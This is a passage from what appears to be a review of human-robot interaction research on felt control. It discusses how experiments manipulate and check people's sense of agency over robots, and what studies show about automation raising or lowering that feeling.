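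### Yoked pairs

A yoked design matches the results more exactly. Participants work in pairs, and one person's choices determine the feedback for both, so the partner gets the same sequence of "correct" and "wrong" whatever they choose. The method is best known from Seligman and Maier's 1967 experiment on helplessness in dogs. Some dogs could end an electric shock by pressing a panel, while their yoked partners received shocks of the same length but could not end them. Because the shocks were the same, a later difference in behavior between paired dogs pointed to control, rather than pain, as the cause. Another group received no shocks, as a baseline.

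Yoking is harder with a robot, because getting what one asked for is both evidence of control and the result the user wants. Suppose Anna asks her robot for cups and bowls, and Ben's robot repeats every trip hers made, regardless of what he asks for. If Ben happens to ask for the same things in the same order, his robot will seem to obey him perfectly. If he asks for other things, he will receive the same items as Anna but fewer of the ones he wanted. The experimenter can reduce this problem by paying both of them a fixed sum for each cup delivered and a smaller one for each bowl, whatever they asked for. They will then earn the same amount, though Ben may still be more disappointed.

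### Remembering a time without control

A third method is to have participants write about a time when they had no control, while a comparison group writes about a time when they had it. This takes a few minutes and needs no equipment. The writing doesn't change how much control anyone has in the laboratory, but the experimenter assumes that the memory will bring back the feeling of having or lacking control.

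Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, analysed what 627 students wrote in a version of the recall task that lets people choose any event. Compared with memories of high control, memories of low control were more often negative, were more often about failure and referred to emotion more. But in 34% of the low-control memories the writer had actively tried to change the situation, and 21% ended well, so they were not all memories of helplessness.

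Another version of the task asks participants to write about a *positive* event that they did or did not bring about. This removes most of the difference in mood, but it changes the kind of control that is missing. Someone who writes about unexpected good luck is thinking about how random life is, not about being unable to get something done.

Bukowski and colleagues then compared three versions of the task in an experiment with 506 people in Poland. Participants recalled a positive event, a negative event or an event of their choice, over which they had had either high or low control. A baseline group described the last time they had walked a familiar route. Recalling a freely chosen event with low control lowered mood by about half a standard deviation, and no other condition lowered it significantly. It was also more tiring than recalling a freely chosen event with high control. Recalling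 a negative event was tiring whether control had been high or low. Relatively many people dropped out when asked to recall a negative event they had controlled, perhaps because such events are hard to think of.

In all three versions, participants who had recalled an uncontrollable event said they had felt less control *when it happened*. Researchers often accept this as proof that the manipulation worked, but it shows only that people followed the instructions. When Bukowski and colleagues asked about control over life in general, ratings were lower after the free and negative versions but not after the positive one, so people can remember being helpless without feeling helpless now. The general question is also an imperfect test, because it covers a person's whole life rather than the present moment, and participants answered it only after the task. Bukowski and colleagues suggest that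 such problems may partly explain why other researchers have struggled to replicate findings based on these tasks.

Writing about a past loss of control, such as a cancelled flight, does not reduce a person's control over a robot. In research on robots, the task could therefore show how people react to a robot when they already feel powerless, but not how a robot makes them feel that way.

### Delay, noise and disobedient robots

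Delay and noise act on the control itself, as in the joystick experiments that Chambon and colleagues reviewed. A delay can leave contingency unchanged, while noise lowers it. If a robot arm always moves half a second after the user pushes the joystick, ΔP is still 1, as long as the experimenter counts late movements. If the arm instead responds at once but picks left or right at random on 40% of trials, it goes left with probability 0.8 when the user pushes left and 0.2 when the user pushes right, so ΔP falls to 0.6. A delay can therefore reduce felt control without reducing the user's influence over where the arm eventually goes.

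Both distortions also make people miss their targets more often, which brings back the problem of failure. The experimenter can enlarge the targets in the distorted condition until hit rates are about equal. Delay also complicates measuring agency with intentional binding, because participants judge intervals of different lengths, and each length needs its own baseline.

The mildest way to manipulate people's sense of control over a robot is to change how it is described. Two groups watch or use the same robot, but one is told that it acts autonomously and the other that it follows instructions. Both groups have the same actual control, so any difference between them must come from what they believe. But "autonomous" may also suggest that the robot is clever, expensive or dangerous. A better comparison would describe the robot as equally advanced to both groups and vary only who is said to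 decide what it does.

A robot that ignores commands comes closest to the situation that interests designers, but it also changes the most things at once. The user gets the wrong object, waits longer, may suspect a fault and can no longer predict what will happen. Comparison robots can separate these effects. To separate disobedience from a bad result, one robot could fetch the right cup but drop it, while another ignores the order and brings something the user likes even better. To separate control from predictability, a robot could announce "bowl" before it leaves, whatever the user has ordered, so that users know what is coming but can't change it.

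### Finding out whether it worked

Experimenters often assume that their manipulation works. In *Construct Validation of Experimental Manipulations in Social Psychology*, Chester and Lasko (2021) examined 348 manipulations from the 2017 issues of the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Researchers had created the vast majority for the study at hand, without validating them beforehand. For roughly two fifths, the only evidence offered was face validity, meaning that the manipulation looked as if it should work. Most of the manipulation checks were single self-report questions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Content From Perspectives on Psychological Science*, only 9% of the manipulations had a pilot test or a check together with a citation to support the validation.

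The other manipulations may still have worked. In VCU News' *An untested foundation?*, an article from the university where both researchers worked, Chester says that their validity is unknown. The figures also come from only one social psychology journal, and research on robots may do better or worse.

A pilot test is the least intrusive way to check that a manipulation worked. A separate group goes through the manipulation and answers questions about it, so the questions can't affect anyone in the main experiment. Pilots can also keep the main questionnaire short. In *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?*, a 2026 study of health communication, the researchers first put their checks in the main questionnaire, found that its length tired participants, and moved the checks to five pilot tests. A pilot of the bowl could also show how long people's sense of control stays reduced, which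 matters if the main measurement comes ten minutes later. However, a pilot can't identify which participants in the main experiment lost their sense of control, and its result may not carry over if the pilot group was very different from them.

To learn whether the manipulation worked on the main participants, the experimenter needs a check within the experiment that measures the feeling the manipulation was meant to change. *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* (Fiedler et al., 2021) separates such manipulation checks from attention checks. "What did the robot bring you?" is only an attention check, since a participant can answer "a bowl" and still have felt fully in control. "How much control did you feel over what the robot brought?" is a manipulation check, although it also reveals what the experimenter is interested in.

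Fiedler et al. set a higher standard. What they call a diagnostic check must show that the manipulation changed the intended variable and also rule out changes in other variables that could explain the result. They examined 175 studies from 2018 issues of the same journal and rated about 5% as attempting this. For the bowl, a diagnostic check would include ratings of mood and of the robot's competence and predictability. If the mood difference is not significant, the experimenter should still report how large a difference the data allow, because a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

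### When to ask, and what to watch instead

Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, argue that a check can itself act as a manipulation. In one experiment they describe, sadness lowered people's ratings of their lives unless they had first described their feelings. In others, finding a memory task easy or difficult affected later judgements only if participants had first rated how easy it was. The risk seems particularly high for control, since people seldom notice their sense of agency until something goes wrong. A user who had shrugged off the bowl might read "I felt that I was in control" and only then decide that they hadn't been.

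Asking at the end of the experiment avoids this, but by then the feeling may have faded, or participants may infer what they felt from what they did later. For example, someone who has just given the robot a terrible review may conclude that it made them feel powerless.

Hauser and colleagues recommend an experiment with four groups to test whether asking the control question affects the ratings. Half of the participants get a cup and half a bowl, and within each half only some answer the control question before they rate the robot. If, to use invented numbers, the bowl lowered liking by 1.0 point among those who answered the question and by 0.3 among those who did not, most of the 1.0-point effect would depend on the question. Researchers rarely run this kind of experiment. Hauser and colleagues looked at 614 empirical papers and found manipulation checks in 204, of which 180 used a verbal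 check that always came at the same point. One reason may be that detecting a difference between two differences takes many more participants than detecting either difference alone.

Experimenters can also record behaviour without asking participants anything, such as how often users repeat an order, how long they wait before stepping in and whether they reach for the stop button. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a 2024 meta-analysis of research on moral dilemmas, found that response time was the most common check on whether a manipulation had changed how carefully people thought. But behaviour can be ambiguous too. A user who repeats an order five times may feel that they are losing control, or may be confident that the robot will obey eventually. Recording is also unobtrusive only if participants ignore it. Hauser and colleagues describe a dispute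 over a failed replication in which researchers had pointed a video camera at participants to check that they followed instructions. A later experiment found the original effect without the camera but not with it, although the difference between the two results was not statistically significant.

### The dispute over manipulation checks

Some psychologists object to manipulation checks even when they don't disturb the experiment. Fayant, Sigall and colleagues (2017), in *On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks*, argue that a successful check can't rule out other explanations. If the bowl lowers both felt control and mood, a check on control will succeed even if mood alone made people dislike the robot. A failed check also proves little, because the question may have been a poor measure. Gruijters (2022), in *Making inferential leaps*, goes further and calls checks uninformative at best.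 Gruijters suggests, among other things, testing how specific a manipulation is and trying to cast doubt on rival explanations instead. Trafimow (2020), in *Why Aviation Researchers Often Should Eschew Manipulation Checks*, adds that checks use resources in a field where equipment and pilots' time are expensive.

Fayant and colleagues also worry that a successful check gives researchers too much confidence. They showed 101 researchers at a psychology conference a summary of an invented experiment, with or without a successful check, and asked how certain they were of its conclusion. The average was 5.12 out of 10 with the check and 4.53 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the survey is weak evidence that checks mislead researchers. About 78% of the researchers said that a check was necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment.

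Fiedler et al. reply that an experiment can't test the effect of lost control unless participants lost it, so researchers need some evidence of that loss. If a check interferes with the experiment, researchers should design a subtler one, run it in separate conditions or rely on a pilot. Fiedler et al. don't demand a check in every experiment, and Fayant et al. accept that checks can be informative in pilot tests. The two sides could therefore both support pilot checks, but they still disagree about how much a successful check should count as evidence.

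Bayes' rule, which Fiedler et al. use to explain what makes an experiment informative, helps with this question. For two competing explanations it can take the form

odds after a result = odds before × P(result | explanation A) / P(result | explanation B)

Suppose the bowl makes people dislike the robot either by lowering felt control (explanation A) or only by putting them in a bad mood (explanation B). Both are equally likely at first, so the odds of A to B are 1. Control ratings then turn out lower after a bowl. Suppose this result has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B, because people in a bad mood may rate everything low. The odds rise to 1.5, which makes A 60% likely. The experimenter also finds that mood has hardly changed, which has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.1 under B. If the two results are independent under each explanation, the odds rise to 1.5 × 8 = 12, and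 A becomes about 92% likely.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each side gets right. The successful check on control added little evidence, as critics of such checks would expect, because the rival explanation also predicted that result. It would have added none if the result had been equally likely under both explanations. The check on mood added much more because the two explanations predicted different results. It also put a rival explanation at risk, as Gruijters recommends.

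The meta-analysis on moral dilemmas gives another reason not to put much weight on a successful manipulation check alone. Of the 58 effect sizes from studies with a check, 56 came from studies that reported success. Effect sizes did not differ significantly between studies that had a successful check and those that did not. These findings concern moral judgement and may not apply to control.

### An example: two videos of a robot

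An online experiment by researchers at TU Wien in Vienna shows how these problems can arise together. The researchers wanted to know whether people dislike robots that seem to have agency, or to act on their own, and whether this depends on how much control people feel. In February 2020, they had 102 people in Austria watch a video of a factory worker and a robot arm assembling a mixer, and imagine being the worker. The participants then answered questions about the robot, their own sense of control and their attitudes to robots.

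Each participant watched one of two videos, chosen at random. In the low-agency video, the worker decided the order of the steps. The robot acted only on command, but could make suggestions if the worker asked for help. In the high-agency video, the robot decided the order and told the worker what to do, although the worker could veto its decisions. The robot also showed the worker, unprompted, how to do a task.

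The robot in the high-agency video was therefore more autonomous, but it also gave the orders, phrased them as commands, and behaved less predictably. Someone who disliked it might have disliked being ordered around by a tablet screen rather than the robot's autonomy. A robot can be autonomous without giving orders, as a robot vacuum cleaner is when it chooses its own route through a house.

The researchers first tested the video and questionnaire on 40 students. Some did not realise that the tablet displaying the messages belonged to the robot arm, so the researchers added an explanation. In the main experiment, participants rated the robot's autonomy from 1 to 5 as a manipulation check. The researchers excluded nine participants whose ratings did not fit the video they had watched, and one outlier, which left 92. This check could show whether the videos had changed perceived autonomy, but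 not whether they had changed the viewers' sense of control, because a person can regard a robot as highly autonomous and still feel in charge of it, as the owner of a robot vacuum cleaner may.

After the video, the researchers measured how much control participants felt, using two statements from Hinds's questionnaire, including "I felt that I was in control". The more agency participants attributed to the robot, the less control they reported. The correlation was moderate (−0.42), with each measure accounting for about 18% of the variation in the other.

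The main analysis then treated felt control as a moderator, a variable that changes the strength of another variable's effect. The researchers concluded that, on three of the four attitude scales, attributing more agency to a robot was associated with more negative attitudes only among people who felt little control. On two of these scales, each additional point of felt control reduced the slope between agency and negative attitudes by 0.10. On the fourth scale, the interaction between agency and felt control was also significant, but the model as a whole was not.

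This analysis is harder to interpret because felt control was correlated with the robot's agency, and the video may have changed both. Felt control may then be a mediator, part of the route by which an autonomous robot affects attitudes. Splitting people by how they felt after the video also undoes some of the benefit of assigning videos at random, because it compares different kinds of people as well as different robots. Viewers had an obvious reason to feel powerless when a robot gave orders, but those who felt that way when the worker gave all the orders are more unusual and may have been uneasy about robots from the start.

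Reanalysing felt control as a mediator would not fully solve the problem. Hauser and colleagues point out that the link between a measured feeling and the final outcome is still a correlation, even in a randomised experiment. In simulations reported in *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (Han and Lee, 2024), such analyses also became unstable when the manipulation was strong and the check measured the feeling accurately. The manipulation and the check then carry nearly the same information, so their effects are hard to separate.

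The Vienna experiment still gives some evidence that the combined changes in the high-agency video made people rate robots less favourably, because viewers were randomly assigned to a video. On a scale from 1 to 8, where higher scores are less favourable, the average was 3.37 for the high-agency video and 2.88 for the low-agency one. This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it would not be after a standard correction for four tests, which requires a p-value below 0.0125. Differences on the other three attitude scales were not significant even without the correction. The study also gives a reason to suspect that a robot's apparent autonomy and a viewer's felt control are linked. It can't show which causes which, or how people feel when they use a robot themselves, since none of the viewers could control this one.

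A stronger test of the researchers' idea would vary autonomy and control separately. Experimenters would randomly assign each viewer to a video in which the robot either plans its own work or follows the worker's plan, and the worker either can or cannot stop it. The robot would use the same polite tone in every video. If autonomy made attitudes worse only when the worker could not stop the robot, then control would moderate the effect of autonomy on attitudes.

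### When dropping people creates an effect

Removing the nine participants who didn't see the robot as autonomous could leave two groups that are no longer comparable, because people's answers after a manipulation may depend on their own character as well as on the manipulation. Yet removing them also seems sensible, since an experiment can hardly reveal the effect of an autonomous robot on people who didn't see it as autonomous.

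Suppose 20 people watch a video of an obedient robot and 20 others watch a video of an autonomous one. Each group contains ten wary people, who score 4 on a scale of negative attitudes toward robots, and ten relaxed people, who score 2. The videos don't change anyone's attitude, so both groups average 3. Wary people tend to see any robot as having a will of its own, so four of those in the obedient-robot group rate the robot as highly autonomous and fail the check. Relaxed people tend to see any robot as a mere machine, so four of those in the autonomous-robot group rate the robot as not autonomous and also fail.

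| | Obedient robot | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 wary, 10 relaxed | 10 wary, 10 relaxed |
| Average attitude | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| People who fail the check | 4 wary | 4 relaxed |
| People who remain | 6 wary, 10 relaxed | 10 wary, 6 relaxed |
| Average attitude of those who remain | 2.75 | 3.25 |

The autonomous robot now seems to make attitudes half a point more negative, although it did not. Comparing failure rates would not have revealed the problem, because the rate is 20% in both groups.

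The same can happen with real data. Political scientists repeated a survey experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino on public support for a nuclear strike, and kept the people who failed the manipulation check. Failure rates were similar in two of the conditions, at 6.4% and 7.5%, but women made up about 25% of those who failed in one and 64% in the other. Dropping people had made the original finding look weaker rather than stronger, so the direction of the error is hard to guess. Nobody can tell from the published results whether the nine exclusions in Vienna mattered, but with 92 people left and a p-value of 0.03, they could have.

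It is safest to analyse everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. Researchers who also want to exclude people can report both results, as *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations* did in 2025. Ten participants in its first experiment failed the check. Leaving them out did not change the findings, and neither did also leaving out five others whose yoked partner had failed. Excluding inattentive people is much less risky if the attention check comes before the manipulation, because the manipulation can't have affected their answers.

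*On the Statistical Analysis of Experiments With Manipulation Checks* recommends instrumental-variables analysis as another way to allow for a manipulation that works only partly. This method uses everyone's data to estimate the effect of the inner state itself. In the simplest form, the researcher divides the manipulation's effect on the outcome by its effect on the state. If a bowl lowers liking by 0.6 points and felt control by 2 points, the estimate is 0.3 points of liking for each point of control. This is correct only if the bowl affects liking entirely through felt control. If the bowl also annoys people, the calculation wrongly attributes the effect of that annoyance to losing control.

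### What a sound study would report

A sound study of the robot and the bowl would begin with a pilot in a separate group. The experimenter would report how much the bowl lowered felt control and how long the drop lasted, along with the exact orders, timings and wording, so that others could repeat the manipulation. The experimenter would also calculate ΔP for each condition from the robot's logs, because a drop in felt control means something different if actual control was unchanged.

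The main experiment would include a robot that obeys but drops the cup, to separate the effect of disobedience from that of a bad result. The experimenters would report ratings of felt control alongside ratings of mood, predictability and the robot's competence, with the size of each difference and its uncertainty. A randomly chosen half of the participants would give these ratings before the main outcome measure, and the other half after it. The experimenters would also report how much the results depended on this order, and whether repeated commands or attempts to stop the robot showed the same pattern as the ratings.

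Finally, the experimenter would report how many people in each condition dropped out or failed a check, and what was known about them beforehand, such as their attitudes to robots. The main result would include everyone who was randomly assigned to a condition and whose outcome could be measured. Beside it, the experimenter would report the result without the people who failed a check, and note that excluding them may have made the comparison unfair.

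## Does more automation mean less felt control?

A household robot can lower its owner's sense of control even when it works as intended. If it detects that the owner is thirsty, picks a drink and serves it, the owner has done almost nothing. Understanding how a surprise affects felt control therefore requires knowing how automation affects it when nothing unexpected happens. The evidence on this conflicts, since people in some experiments felt less in control with each step that a machine took over, while in others a machine's help made them feel more in control.

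### Handing over a flight step by step

The best-known evidence of a loss of felt control comes from *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012). Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, with no particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft. On each trial, another aircraft appeared in its path, and the computer marked it with a red circle. Avoiding the other aircraft took three steps, which the participant and the computer shared in four different ways.

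| Level of automation | Chooses the new heading | Sets it with a scroll wheel | Presses the button to carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Participant | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision | Computer | Participant | Participant |
| Automatic decision and setting | Computer | Computer | Participant |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Between 0.75 and 2.25 seconds after the last step, a message reported whether the manoeuvre had worked. Participants estimated this delay on every trial, which gave a measure of intentional binding. Under full automation, a light and a sound replaced their button press as the start of the delay. After nine trials at each level of automation, participants rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

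With each increase in automation, people judged the delay to be longer, which indicates weaker binding, and gave lower ratings. With other sources of variation set aside, the level of automation accounted for 69% of the variance in the time estimates and 79% of the variance in the ratings. Within individuals, estimated delay and rating had an average correlation of −0.84. This is weaker evidence of a link than it looks, because each person's correlation rests on four points, and any two measures that change steadily over four levels will correlate strongly.

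To some extent the ratings were accurate, since participants did less as the level of automation rose. But at the first three levels the aircraft turned only if the participant pressed the button, so ΔP between pressing and turning was 1 at each of those levels. The participant's influence over the direction of the turn did shrink, and people apparently counted choosing and setting the heading as part of causing the manoeuvre. Berberian and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency depends on more than comparing a result with a prediction, because work done before the button press changed how people experienced what came after it.

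The binding result is weaker than the rating result. Automation made no significant difference to binding at the shortest delay. Attention could also explain part of the effect, since participants had less to do when the computer did more.

### When help raises the feeling of control

*The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) found the opposite effect in a simpler task. Seventeen students used the left and right keys to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible. The dot responded 100, 400 or 700 ms after each key press. In half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, it ignored any command that would have turned the dot away from the square when the dot was heading within 90 degrees of it. It ignored about 32% of key presses at the shortest delay and 50% at the longest.

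At the two longer delays, participants felt more in control when the computer ignored their mistakes. Only one participant noticed that many commands had no effect while the dot was heading for the square. At the 100 ms delay, this help didn't change felt control, but it didn't significantly change speed either, because people could steer well without it.

In one sense the participants had lost actual control, since they could no longer turn the dot away from the square when it was roughly on course. But few of them would have wanted to do that. The commands that served their purpose still worked, so the computer mainly blocked commands they gave by mistake.

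Wen and colleagues explain the result by goal-directed inference, in which people assume they will reach the goal if they are in control, and so treat reaching it as a sign that they were in control. In the statistical analysis, help was related to felt control only through better performance. Delay, however, also affected felt control apart from performance. With help and a 400 ms delay, participants did about as well as they did without help at a 100 ms delay, but they felt less in control. Good performance can therefore offset only part of the effect of a delayed response.

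The researchers did not set performance directly, so the link between performance and felt control is a correlation. *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency* (Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe, 2018) came closer to isolating the effect of the outcome. Participants steered a dot that responded with a delay around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. Reaching the target counted as a success if it was white at that moment and a failure if it was blue. The steering was almost identical in both cases, but participants reported more control after a success.

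### How much can a machine take over?

Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, varied the amount of help more finely. In two experiments with 30 people each, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor at the centre of a moving bar. Without telling them, the computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed share, *a*:

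visible error = (1 − *a*) × the participant's own error

At 90% automation (*a* = 0.9), a cursor that the joystick alone would have put 100 pixels off centre appeared only 10 pixels off. At 100%, the cursor followed the bar perfectly and the joystick had no effect. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had felt and how well they had performed.

Participants rated their performance higher at every level of help than without help. Their felt control was significantly higher than in the unassisted condition at 33% help, did not differ significantly from it at 66%, 80%, 85% or 90%, and fell below it at 95% and 100%. These results suggest that a little help raised felt control, and that much more help did not lower it below the unassisted level until the computer was correcting nearly all of the error. They support this reading better than Ueda and colleagues' description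 of a sense of agency that grows with automation until about 90%.

The 90% figure is also the share of the error the computer removed, not the share of the work it did. Participants had to keep moving the joystick at every level, because the cursor vanished if they stopped for more than a second. A system that didn't need constant input from its user might reduce felt control at a much lower level of automation.

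### Why people stop taking the credit

Participants in the joystick task could see only the corrected cursor. They had practised without help, so they knew roughly how well they could track the bar. When the computer removed a third of the error, the result looked like their own tracking on a good day. When it removed 95%, the result looked better than anything they could have done alone.

Participants' own tracking also got worse as help increased, perhaps because the corrected cursor showed them too little of their error for them to correct it. The gap between what they did and what they saw therefore grew both because the system corrected more and because they tracked less accurately. Ueda and colleagues found in a post hoc analysis that larger gaps went with lower ratings of control.

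Bayes' rule shows how a better result can first raise felt control and then lower it, once the result is too good for the person to have plausibly produced it. In an example with invented numbers, someone thinks it equally likely that they or the computer is steering. Fairly good tracking has a probability of 0.6 if they are steering and 0.3 if the computer is, since the computer would usually do even better. Seeing fairly good tracking therefore raises their belief that they are steering from 0.5 to 0.67. Perfect tracking has a probability of 0.02 if they are steering and 0.6 if the computer is, so seeing it instead would lower their belief from 0.5 to about 0.03.

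Help can raise people's sense of agency even when they know about it. Wen and colleagues' review of driving automation reports that another group found this when they repeated the dot experiment. The level of automation at which people stop taking credit for the system's help probably varies too. Ueda and colleagues suggest that it could be above 90% for a tanker, which responds so slowly that its operator can't easily predict what their own steering would have achieved.

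### Help that people can feel

Automation can improve results and still reduce felt control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) studied a robot that combined the user's commands with its own. They found that giving the robot more autonomy improved performance but reduced the user's sense of agency.

The driving review describes a similar loss in a simulator that corrected the steering only when the car was leaving the road. Drivers reported less agency than when they drove without help, even though corrections were seldom needed. Wen and colleagues suggest that drivers could easily notice the corrections. When the car moves against the steering wheel, the driver has direct evidence that something else is steering, but a student whose dot fails to make a wrong turn may not notice anything.

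A study of a remotely operated construction machine, also in the review, compared two kinds of help. Blending the operator's path with an ideal one improved performance and kept felt control close to the level of manual operation. Felt control dropped sharply when the system instead helped the operator reach the goal. According to the review, this help gave operators poor feedback about the effects of their own movements. For the best combination of performance and felt control, the machine should respond visibly to each movement and arrive where the operator intended.

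### A robot that could have acted

Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, found a loss of felt control on trials where the machine did nothing, unlike the losses described so far, which came with something the machine did. Thirty participants watched a balloon inflate towards a pin on a screen and could stop it by tapping a cube. The later they stopped it, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if it burst. They played some blocks alone and others opposite a small robot called Cozmo, which had its own cube. If Cozmo stopped the balloon instead, the participant lost no points.

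On trials where participants stopped the balloon themselves, they rated their control over the number of points lost at 6.50 out of 8 when alone and 6.23 when Cozmo could have acted. They lost slightly fewer points with Cozmo there, so worse results can't explain the drop. A light on the screen showed who had acted, so confusion about that can't explain it either. In a later experiment with 26 people in the analysis, ratings fell by a similar amount whether the partner was Cozmo or a human.

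Ciardo and colleagues propose that people automatically think about what another agent might do, which makes it harder to choose their own action. This fits the earlier evidence that ease of choosing contributes to the sense of control. To test whether an intentional agent was necessary, they replaced Cozmo with a faulty air pump that sometimes stopped inflating the balloon. Control ratings did not differ significantly between the faulty pump (5.72) and a working one (5.82).

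The pump experiment is suggestive but not conclusive, because it used different participants, whose ratings were lower overall, and the researchers did not directly test whether the 0.27-point drop with Cozmo was larger than the 0.10-point drop with the pump. Participants' sense of agency was also not significantly related to how humanlike, lively or intelligent they thought Cozmo was. The effect itself appeared twice, but it is small. Sharing a task with a capable robot seems to reduce felt control slightly, even when the robot leaves everything to the user.

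### Agency over what a robot does

A robot's actions can also produce a sign of agency in someone who is only watching. Roselli, Ciardo and colleagues (2022), in *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency*, had participants press a key or watch the humanoid robot iCub press one. In some blocks, a tone followed each press. Participants used the clock method to report when each press occurred.

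Binding appeared for both kinds of press. Based on the statistical model, the perceived time of the press shifted towards the tone by about 19 ms for participants' own presses and 11 ms for the robot's. Roselli and colleagues regard these shifts as comparable because the difference was not significant, but the p-value of 0.05 was borderline. People who were more inclined beforehand to attribute intentions to robots judged that iCub's presses happened later when a tone followed.

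The researchers interpret this as vicarious agency, a sense of agency over someone else's action. However, the participants did not rate their control, and they had no influence over when iCub pressed its key. If binding reflects perceived causes, as its critics argue, the participants may have seen the robot's press as the cause of the tone. The experiment also did not include a robot with a different shape, so it can't show that iCub's human form mattered.

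Even so, the result helps interpret the flight task, where participants under full automation saw no one press anything, only a light that came on with a sound. Part of the drop in binding may have come from the absence of a visible action rather than from the loss of the participant's own role. Ratings may also miss a sense of *joint* agency, the feeling of having done something together. *When performing actions with robots* (Navare, Ciardo and colleagues, 2024) links this sense to the belief that a robot acts intentionally. A person could feel that "we" did it while giving a low rating to "I was in control".

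### Feeling in control and wanting to be

People do not always choose the robot that makes them feel most in control. In *How does peoples' perception of control depend on the criticality*, Chanseau, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2019) invited 50 people to a house near their university, where a robot called Sunflower did four tasks with each of them. Everyone tried both a fully autonomous and a semi-autonomous version of each task.

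| Task | What the user decided in the semi-autonomous version | Preferred semi-autonomous | Preferred autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a Lego figure | When to see the next instruction | 78% | 20% |
| Booking a blood test | The appointment and the reminder | 84% | 12% |
| Dancing | Which steps the robot copied | 48% | 26% |
| Carrying biscuits | The robot's route, by voice command | 18% | 78% |

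Participants felt more in control of the semi-autonomous version in all four tasks, but most preferred the autonomous robot for the biscuit task. They said it was faster and that they did not want to micromanage it. Some, however, felt infantilised when the robot chose the medical appointment. Participants' general desire for control did not predict which version they preferred. Chanseau and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people also preferred a companion robot that started a cleaning robot without asking them first.

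The biscuit result may mean that participants rejected a clumsy way of steering rather than steering itself, so it does not show that people will give up good control for convenience. Voice commands reached Sunflower through a hidden experimenter, which caused delays. Its navigation system also chose its own path, so it sometimes turned left first when told to turn right.

*Preserving Sense of Agency*, the survey about household robots, shows that autonomy is only one of the things that lower felt control. Its statistical model predicts a rating of 3.4 out of 5 for a robot that the user controls directly, 2.5 for an autonomous robot programmed by the user, and 1.5 for one programmed by the manufacturer. For a robot that a professional operates remotely, the model's coefficients give about 1.4. That robot has no autonomy, but the user decides as little about its movements as they do with the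 manufacturer-programmed robot. Felt control seems to fall when a company, an operator or a machine makes the decisions instead of the user.

Preferences in the survey depended on risk. For watering plants and fetching the post, most respondents favoured one of the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine, they favoured the robot they controlled themselves and ranked the manufacturer's autonomous robot last. The survey had only 21 respondents, all aged 18 to 34, who imagined the robots rather than using them.

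### Why the results differ

The most important difference between the experiments is probably what the machine took over. In the flight task, it took over decisions, starting with the choice of heading. In the dot and joystick tasks, participants kept their goal and the machine corrected how they pursued it. A robot that steadies its owner's joystick movements to help pick up a cup should therefore affect the owner's sense of control differently from one that chooses what to pick up, even if both do the same amount of work.

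Corrections raise felt control only when the user is struggling enough to benefit and can believe the improved result is their own work. Students struggled enough at the longer delays but not at 100 ms. Believing the result is their own becomes difficult for users when the machine visibly overrides a movement or performs far better than they could. These conditions would explain why hidden help with a dot raised ratings while noticeable help with steering a car lowered them. They may also explain the loss of felt control with the assistive robot, if its users could tell when it departed from their commands.

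Participants also answered different questions. In the flight task they rated how strongly they had *caused* a manoeuvre, and a person who only pressed a button to approve the computer's plan had good reason to give a low rating. In the dot and joystick tasks they rated whether something on the screen had been *under their control*, and a smooth run towards the goal would encourage a high rating. Neither the dot nor the joystick experiment measured binding, so it is unknown whether the higher ratings would have come with stronger binding.

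Because the flight task differed from the other two in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each difference contributed. An experimenter could test this with a single joystick task that has two targets. The computer would either choose the target or correct the tracking, sometimes with the participant's knowledge and sometimes without it. Every participant would answer both questions. If the choice of target matters most, felt control should fall when the computer chooses, even if tracking improves.

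Studies of unexpected behavior therefore need to compare an autonomous robot that does the wrong thing with an equally autonomous robot that does what was asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate their control at 6 out of 7 when they steer a robot to a cup themselves, 4.5 when an autonomous robot brings the cup they asked for, and 3 when the same robot brings a bowl instead. Bringing the wrong object lowers the rating by 1.5 points. Comparing the bowl with manual steering would put the drop at 3 points, because it would include the 1.5 points lost even when the autonomous robot brings the cup.

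## What happens when a system does something the user did not ask for?

A robot can depart from its orders without making a mistake. If a user asks for the blue cup, the robot might find it dirty and bring a green one that is otherwise identical. The user still gets a drink, but the robot has overridden their choice. Such departures differ in how much influence the user keeps and how easily the user can predict them.

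| What the robot does | Example | Does the order still matter? | Can the user foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeys | Brings the green cup instead of the blue one | Partly, since the robot does bring a cup | Yes, if the robot disobeys for a consistent reason |
| Acts unasked | Brings tea when nobody has spoken | There was no order, though the user may be able to refuse | Yes, if it keeps to a routine |
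| Behaves at random | Brings a cup or a bowl, whatever the order | No | No |
| Adapts in a way the user can't follow | Half-fills the cup because it has detected that the user's hand shakes | Yes, but so does behaviour the user never meant as an order | Only if the user works out the rule |

Users draw some of these distinctions themselves. One participant in *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* said that some robots had responded to requests while others had acted independently, and that in both cases it mattered a lot whether the robot did what was expected.

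### A robot that picks a different box

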